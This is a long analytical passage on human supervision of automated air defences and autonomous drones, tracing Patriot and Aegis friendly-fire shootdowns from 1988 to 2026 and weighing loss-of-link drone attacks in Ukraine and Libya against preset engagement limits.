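The directive's exemption for supervised air defences rests on the assumption that a crew can watch a fast machine and stop it when it makes a mistake. That assumption has been tested in combat with two American missile systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both have a long record of successful defence, but crews of both have also shot down aircraft by mistake.

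Much of what the public knows about the Patriot system's mistakes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper that warned about automating air defence. After Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Army asked his laboratory to explain what had gone wrong.

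### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer classifies the objects on its radar and ranks the threats, but it cannot launch a missile until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can also abort the missile in flight. The human is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, which is why the literature uses both labels for Patriot.

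Engineers adapted the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave approval and the computer then ran the battle. This was reasonable because almost anything arriving from above was likely to be a warhead, and a missed one could destroy a city. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where friendly aircraft mix with hostile ones and the computer has far more chances to confuse them. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

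That practice changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but crews shot none down, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch as an example of "trading" control, in which the computer takes over a task completely instead of sharing it with a person. Someone then has to recognise when to take control back.

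### The Tornado

Early in the invasion of Iraq, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives enough detail to reconstruct the events fairly closely.

Before take-off, ground crew tested the aircraft's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show radar operators that the aircraft is friendly. The equipment passed but later failed, probably because it lost power, with no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

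The Tornado then began its descent, and its flight path matched the profile that Patriot's computer used for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the object's IFF and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

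The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the object as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than 10 seconds. The longer time looks better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. However, the two times may be measured from different starting points.

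Even a full minute would have helped little, because the crew had very little to check the symbol against. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

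The board listed eight contributory factors, from Patriot's classification criteria to the planning of flight routes. The crew noticed the object and had some time, so the weak point was how they identified it. Most of what might have helped them identify it correctly was already missing before the Tornado appeared on the screen.

Patriot also probably did not fire on its own in this case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it describes a crew that checked the IFF and then launched the missile, which fits a human in the loop better than a human on the loop.

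### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot could fire again. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still detect and classify an object and select it as a target, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This improvised intervention point moved the human from on the loop to in the loop.

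The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. First, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. The tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and needed only an available launcher, so the first one to become ready fired. Hawley gives this order of events but no clock times, and the Army's own inquiry reports are classified.

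The missile flew towards a target that did not exist. This type of missile switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be in the area, and the missile shot it down, killing the pilot.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The improvised safeguard made this mistake easy because returning a launcher to ready status, previously a routine preparation, was now also the final approval to fire. The director had in effect given that approval without knowing it. An approval step works only if the person giving approval knows they are doing so, which is much easier if the control has no other purpose.

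The operator could still abort the missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence at the time to do so, and it recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to end the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he has never believed they knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

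The board and Hawley could both be right, because evidence can be on a screen without anyone understanding it in time. To abort, the director would have had to realise that an order to prepare had caused a launch, and then that the ballistic missile did not exist, while the interceptor was in the air. If the missile had been real, aborting would have let it through. Outsiders cannot judge how clear the evidence was, but the British board supports Hawley on the training. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training left them badly prepared to doubt the computer within seconds.

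### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the 2003 war. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in two they destroyed friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18%. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, considered this rate unacceptable and asked for Hawley's investigation.

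The percentage is the share of American engagements that hit the wrong target. It leaves out every aircraft that passed safely, so the chance that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft within range was much lower. A standard 95% confidence interval for two cases in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%, so the percentage is also a poor guide to how often Patriot would err in another war. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003, but in the third, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

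Both errors occurred because the computer misclassified what it detected, taking the Tornado for one kind of missile and radar interference for another. The system did well against real ballistic missiles, which were the reason crews had turned to automation in 1991. This is another example of the automation conundrum, in which a system's success gives its crew less reason to check the computer.

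### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He first criticises the automatic mode, which he calls mostly "all-or-none". An operator could let it run or stop it, but had few "decision leverage points", where a person could influence the computer's decisions without taking over the whole battle. For example, a supervisor who distrusted one kind of track needed a way to hold fire on that kind alone.

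He also calls the firing logic "brittle", meaning that it worked on clear cases and failed on ambiguous ones. Operational tests before the war had revealed classification errors, but the developers did not fully correct them, and Hawley found that the crews' training never covered them. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could.

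Patriot crews were poorly prepared to catch the system's errors. After 1991 the Army shortened their training and put less experienced people at the controls. It drilled crews in fixed routines, which made them fast at procedures but gave them little practice in recognising a false alarm. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The work also made it hard for crews to stay attentive. Vane asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the crew must also work out what the system has been doing. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

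Rules about human control did little to prevent this. For about 20 years, American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet it by having a "warm body" at the console. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be treated the same way.

Hawley had warned about these dangers since 1992 and made much of his diagnosis before the accidents. That makes it more credible, though his earlier views may also have inclined him to find what he already believed. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in 2004 and recommended more of a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with training that included confusing scenarios and surprises. Hawley's diagnosis explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, in which broken and missing equipment would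 have misled even a well-trained crew.

Hawley says that people are "very poor" at supervising automation and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He still wants to keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He recommends that armies treat such systems as fallible, train crews on hard cases and let trust grow with experience. If he is right about human limits, this would reduce accidents but not end them. He accepts this, and describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in systems with many interacting parts.

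### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get that permission. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again during the campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. The rule prevented further friendly fire but removed most of the protection Patriot was there to provide. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

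The Army then replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a dedicated control, Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers stay ready, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This again separates preparing a launcher from approving a shot, which corrects the flaw that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have given consent, so the control does not prevent shootdowns like that one.

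To improve the crew's judgement, the Army experimented with a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which would collect more information and take over the decision to fire from the two people in a van. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to query the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong.

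In a 2006 operational test, soldiers tried out new Patriot software and the larger command post. Hawley reported that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". Some of the same human errors had returned. After a later test, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team had demonstrated better training with a unit of soldiers, but he wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the Army bought equipment for it without reorganising the training itself, and kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017, he wrote that the same kinds of human error still occurred when a test departed from its script.

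These tests deliberately include difficult situations, so they cannot give a rate for real operations. But they show that the crews' ability to catch errors had improved less than the Army's procedures had.

### How the Navy uses Aegis

Aegis can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing by itself. The table follows Kahn and colleagues' function-by-function comparison of the two systems.

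| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Operator judges each radar track | Operator judges each radar track |
| Automatic identification | One automatic mode | Separate rules for querying IFF, assigning an identity and removing false tracks |
| Recommending a shot | Semi-automatic mode; operator must fire | "Auto SM" rule; operator must fire |
| Firing without approval | Automatic mode, unless a person halts it | "Auto-Special" rule, unless a person halts it |

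The Navy calls each of these sets of rules a doctrine. A crew can activate the identification doctrines one at a time or together and adjust the automation in advance to suit the situation. For example, they can have the computer query the IFF of everything within a certain area but leave the decisions about identity to people. These are the kind of leverage points that Hawley found missing in Patriot, though most of them, like preset limits, come before the battle.

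The larger difference is in how the two services have used their systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the automation is running. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to send friendly aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A Navy crew in a hurry would therefore have drawn the same conclusion from a missing IFF reply as the Patriot crew did about the Tornado.

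### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and the ship fired based on their report.

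The crew were under great strain. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the same time, they had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. They expected an attack and mistook contrary data for evidence of one.

On the Vincennes, the computer was right and people overruled it or never took in what it showed, nearly the reverse of the F/A-18 case, in which people failed to correct a computer that was wrong. Having a human in the loop added an error that the computer had not made, which shows that moving a decision from a computer to a trained team does not always make it safer. It does not prove that Aegis would have spared the airliner in its fully automatic setting, because the outcome would have depended on the parameters the crew had chosen. The Army modelled its planned Fire Coordination Center on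 the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, the room in which the Vincennes crew made their mistake.

### USS Gettysburg

At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024 (early on 22 December local time), 36 years after the Vincennes shootdown, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two American fighter jets over the Red Sea. The F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more of these weapons.

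Problems had been building for hours. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to the Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew's screens showed the two jets as "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's IFF equipment was not working properly and that the people on watch did not know it. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired.

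The cruiser launched two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew thought the missile was aimed at a drone until they saw it turn towards them, and they ejected in time. The second crew accelerated and watched the other missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. Meanwhile, at 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

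Five minutes was too long to save the second jet, whose crew had at most about a minute between the first warning and the launch. It could still have mattered for a third jet, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him, and TWZ quotes their finding that it was "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Hawley's complaint about hindsight applies here too, since information available on a ship is of little use to a captain who is unaware of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames poor cohesion across the strike group, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the naval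 term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

Published accounts describe the shots as the captain's decision, so there was a human in the loop. The crew mistakenly trusted their instruments. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. On these systems, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or one whose reply the ship cannot process, looks the same as an enemy with no transponder.

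The more often IFF equipment fails, the weaker the evidence that an aircraft which does not reply is hostile. Suppose that 50 friendly aircraft approach a ship for every enemy missile, and that IFF fails for 2% of them. One friendly aircraft will then fail to reply for every enemy missile. If the failure rate rises to 20%, ten will. Speed, altitude and course also help to tell friendly and hostile tracks apart, but a crew that does not know about the fault will treat the lack of a reply as much stronger evidence than it is. Telling the people on watch that IFF was unreliable would have been easy and might have improved their judgement more than extra time would have.

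The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Other crews had been relying on the same faulty software, so the captain's dismissal was a small part of the remedy. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, written soon after the incident, describes the Gettysburg's sensors and networks as a great advance on those of the Vincennes, which made the shootdown puzzling. The investigation largely explained it by finding that several of those improvements were not working that night and the crew did not know.

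### Losses in 2026

The Navy's Gettysburg investigation, released in December 2025, is the only detailed official finding from 2025 or 2026 on an air-defence shootdown of this kind. Two later incidents may still lead to others.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would use this phrase instead of "friendly fire". The crews of the Gettysburg and the Vincennes aimed accurately at aircraft they had misidentified, so the phrase does not describe those shootdowns well. Because one aircraft fired on another, the F-16 case also falls outside the subject of this section unless investigators find that a ship or ground battery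 supplied the target.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 could be more relevant. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot and its software. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, and Janes described a similar report as uncorroborated. No official finding on the cause was public by early December 2026. The incident has little to do with Patriot's automation if a fighter pilot fired the missiles, and even if a Patriot battery did, investigators would still need to establish which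 mode it was in and whether anyone approved the shots.

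## Drones that complete an attack after losing contact

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight because the crew and the missile stay in contact. Drone operators in Ukraine often lose that option. Both armies jam radio signals, drowning out the link between a drone and its operator with noise. Hills, buildings and distance can also break the link.

Once a drone loses its link, nobody can approve, redirect or veto its attack. If the operator had already locked it on to a target, the last human decision was the choice of that target. Otherwise, it was the decision to launch, together with any limits people had set beforehand on area, time or target type.

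Most drones cannot attack without a link to their operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS describes most unmanned systems that lose contact as "scrap", because they fall out of the sky or drift off course. This gives targets and bystanders some crude protection, which disappears when onboard software can finish the attack.

### From target lock back to launch

The table places five weapons in order, from the latest human decision to the earliest.

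| Weapon | Last human decision | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Altius | Approval of the attack | No attack without approval, under the reported procedure |
| Switchblade 600 | Choice of target, before the final dive | Keeps pursuing the chosen target |
| Operation Spiderweb drones | Choice of a target group on a screen | Can rank targets and complete the attack |
| Harpy | Launch towards an area | No change, since it needs no link |
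| V2U | Launch, if Ukrainian intelligence is right | Searches for a target and selects one |

An operator reportedly approves each Altius attack, although the drone could complete one on its own. Just Security attributes this restraint to both the system's design and its operating procedure. If drones keep failing because jamming blocks approval, a commander has an obvious reason to relax the procedure.

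The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment. According to Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that with many Ukrainian drones that have onboard guidance, the pilot likewise flies to the area, confirms a target and lets the drone fly the last stretch itself. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone strikes by itself, but only after operators have determined the target.

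These drones usually fly only a short distance without a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts it at the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in about 4 to 36 seconds. The distance is growing, however. According to CSIS, the range at which software can recognise a target has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At the same speed, a drone takes 72 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. A target that far away also looks smaller on the pilot's screen, so the pilot may be deciding earlier and on poorer evidence.

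Software had a slightly larger role in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal and use its camera to identify and prioritise targets. This division of work suits an airfield because parked bombers don't move, are easy to distinguish from other objects, and have few civilians nearby. The results would be much less predictable if the same software were used against a column of vehicles on a public road.

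Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, classifies the Harpy as a weapon whose last human decision is the launch, so losing contact after that changes nothing. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disagreed. In emails to Saxon in 2015, the company wrote that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But its promotional material described a weapon that operated autonomously and loitered "for many hours" while it detected and attacked radars. The company may have had different versions in mind, or it may have counted the people who decide before launch which kinds of radar to attack, though by that standard almost any weapon has a human in the loop.

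### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described the V2U, a Russian drone, in June 2025. Its "key feature" is the ability to search for and select targets using AI, according to a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert cited in *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025).

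Both sources work for or with the army these drones attack, so they have access to the wreckage but also a reason to stress the danger. Wreckage can show what a drone can do, but not necessarily what it did on a particular flight. An operator can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network, so the same drone may have a human in the loop only while the connection works.

Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2U drones formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived on vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming that the victims were civilians and that the drones chose them. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its programmers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as valid targets because soldiers on both sides drive them. A third possibility is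 that a person picked the targets. Only the first explanation is a failure of the machine, since in the other two people made the decision, though at different times.

Even a careful programmer would struggle with such a scene. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike anything else the drone is likely to find. But both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport, and a camera image of the outside of a van doesn't show whether it is carrying ammunition or parcels.

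Specialists disagree about whether the V2U is fully autonomous. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, yet it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous". In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that existing autonomy is limited to single tasks, such as tracking and final guidance. Much of the disagreement comes from how demanding the definition of autonomy is. CSIS expects a truly autonomous drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike. Under the American directive, a weapon only has to be able to select and engage a target without further human input, so a drone could meet that definition without meeting CSIS's.

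### Jammed drones over Kyiv

Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves, and some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that when Ukrainian jamming affects these drones, the standard program makes them keep looking for a target for as long as they have fuel, while another makes them strike anywhere. His account comes from a summary of a Financial Times report in Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026). He also believes that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*.

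If Beskrestnov is right, both programs do the opposite of what a fail-safe should do. A drone that has lost its way could end its attack over open ground, but these drones attack something else instead. The person who wrote or chose the program made that decision before take-off, without knowing which building would be underneath. Defenders who jam a drone may therefore save its intended target but endanger another one.

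On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people. The damage alone cannot show which program the drone was running, because a drone that reached its intended target would have left a similar hole in the roof. Kryzhanivska also cites a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours and believes that Russia is using the city to calibrate their guidance. If he is right, Russia is using an inhabited capital for the kind of testing that American policy requires before a weapon enters service.

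### What happened in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The claim rests on a few sentences in a 548-page report about an arms embargo. In 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

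Both sentences leave room for doubt. The word "or" means that remotely piloted drones could have carried out all the attacks on the convoys. The remark about programming describes how people had set up the weapons but does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The passage gives no place, date or death toll for such an attack. A commentary reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* links the passage to an offensive in March 2020. But the panel's list of illegal arms transfers lists the Kargu-2 under 27 May, the day the panel identified it, which does not establish when the drones arrived or how anyone used them.

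STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu, denies that the drone attacks by itself. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times, and STM's product brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, assigns the whole strike to the operator. Yet STM had also described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. The drone may have two modes, in which case the brochure describes only one of them and doesn't show which one soldiers used in Libya.

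Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the army had a clear system for issuing the final order. If so, the drone did not attack without orders, but a soldier may still have ordered a launch and let the drone find the target. TurDef objects that the panel relied on people it did not name. That is a fair complaint, but Turkey and STM have an interest in disputing the panel's findings, because the panel held Turkey responsible for sending the drone to Libya in breach of the embargo.

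There is therefore no proof that anyone used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode there, or that it killed anyone in that mode. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* acknowledges both gaps in its text, despite the title. An autonomous attack looks the same from the ground as a piloted one, but logs from the drone or testimony from its operators could fill both gaps.

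### Hit rates and the people who report them

Armies accept the lack of supervision because drones that finish their own attacks appear to hit their targets far more often. The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, who also co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*. Her March 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine put the success rate at about 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. At the higher rate, an army could destroy a target with one or two drones rather than eight or nine.

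Bondar's numbers come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. The manufacturers sell the guidance systems, and Ukrainian officials want foreign support for their drone programme. Nover notes in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Bondar once advised Ukraine's government. This does not make the numbers wrong, and people who fly these missions know things that outsiders do not. But pilots may also save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets, which would inflate the difference.

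The gain depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar calls it a three- to fourfold improvement, which is close to the lowest figure her ranges allow (70 divided by 20 is 3.5), while their midpoints would give fivefold. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so their success rate would rise by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7. Autonomous guidance seems to help novices most, which is part of its appeal to an army short of soldiers, since training takes between half an hour and a day.

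The success rate is also the wrong measure for judging oversight, because it doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right target. A drone succeeds if it comes down within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of the chosen target. If the pilot mistook a farmer's truck for an army one, a direct hit on the truck would count as a success. Better guidance should protect bystanders by reducing the number of drones that stray into something else, but it cannot correct the choice of target and leaves the pilot less time to do so.

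It is uncertain how common these drones are. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year, though Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine had published no official goal for this, and her estimate is not a count of drones in use. In 2026 CSIS described target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine but gave no percentage. A pilot still chooses the target for most of these drones.

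Some drones keep their link to the pilot despite jamming by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries commands without a radio signal that could be jammed. These drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The cable may snap and limits how far the drone can fly, but at short range an army can often use it to overcome jamming, and while it holds, the pilot can break off the attack until the last moment.

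### Can preset limits replace a supervisor?

Drones on longer flights can seldom use a cable. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that human judgement is not essential at the moment of attack. In his view, commanders can meet their legal duties with nobody watching the strike if they confine the drone to an area where they expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep it free of them.

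The obvious objection is that the scene changes after launch. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h loses contact and reaches its target area 12 minutes later. It has covered 20 kilometres in that time, and its commander's last look at the area is 12 minutes old. Soldiers may have left, and a bus or an ambulance may have arrived. How much this matters can be estimated roughly:

expected wrong candidates = civilian arrivals per minute × minutes out of contact × share the software mistakes for targets

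If a drone is out of contact for 12 minutes, one civilian vehicle enters the area every ten minutes on average, and the software mistakes one in ten of them for a military vehicle, the expected number of such mistakes is 0.1 × 12 × 0.1 = 0.12 per flight, or about 12 in a hundred flights. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance that at least one civilian vehicle enters the area while the drone is out of contact is about 70%. With three minutes out of contact, it would be about 26%.

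Each preset limit reduces one of the three factors. A limit on area can keep the drone away from busy roads, a time limit reduces the minutes, and a narrow target type makes mistakes rarer. These reductions multiply, which makes Nasu's argument stronger than it first appears. In a quiet place, good limits may protect people better than an attentive operator. Over a stretch of sea with a hundredth of the traffic, 0.12 would fall to 0.0012, whereas a supervisor who caught half of all mistakes would reduce it only to 0.06.

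But someone has to estimate the factors in advance, and in war the estimates can quickly become wrong. A road that carries six civilian vehicles an hour on a normal morning may carry hundreds once people start to flee. A supervisor with a working link would see the cars, but a drone that had lost contact would keep applying limits set for a quiet road, with many more chances to make a mistake.

Surrender is an even harder problem, because the calculation does not include it. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or trying to surrender when the drone arrives, and the law of war then forbids the attack. Nasu accepts that software may fail to recognise someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. It might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, but some people who want to surrender cannot let go of theirs. He adds that knowingly sending a drone that cannot spare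 such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is illegal. Confining the drone to a set area does not solve this problem, but restricting it to unoccupied equipment would help if it could tell whether the equipment was occupied.

The law also requires commanders to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander who learns that a bus has driven into the area cannot cancel the attack if the drone is out of contact. Nasu would probably answer that the commander's duty was to take feasible precautions before launch. This may be a sound defence for the commander, but it does not protect the people on the bus, and it gives armies less reason to pay for a link that survives jamming.

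Nasu also asks why a drone that picks out soldiers is considered less humane than artillery, which kills everyone in the area it hits and can't be recalled either. The comparison is fair if the drone replaces a barrage, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a Harpy can search for hours. Time out of contact is therefore a better basis for a rule than the presence of AI. The American directive already requires an attack to stay within limits set by its commander, and some governments want a treaty to limit duration and area, but either kind of rule can still allow a long search.

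A stricter version might give a drone one minute after the link fails to finish attacking a target that a person had already confirmed, and make it break off in every other case. At 100 km/h, a drone flies about 1.7 kilometres in a minute. That is enough for most final approaches in Ukraine, so the limit would preserve most of the gain in hit rates. It would rule out the 12-minute flight, the Harpy's search and the jammed drone looking for another building in Kyiv. However, it would work only if the attacker were willing to adopt it, because the people who choose the target also choose what the drone does after losing contact.

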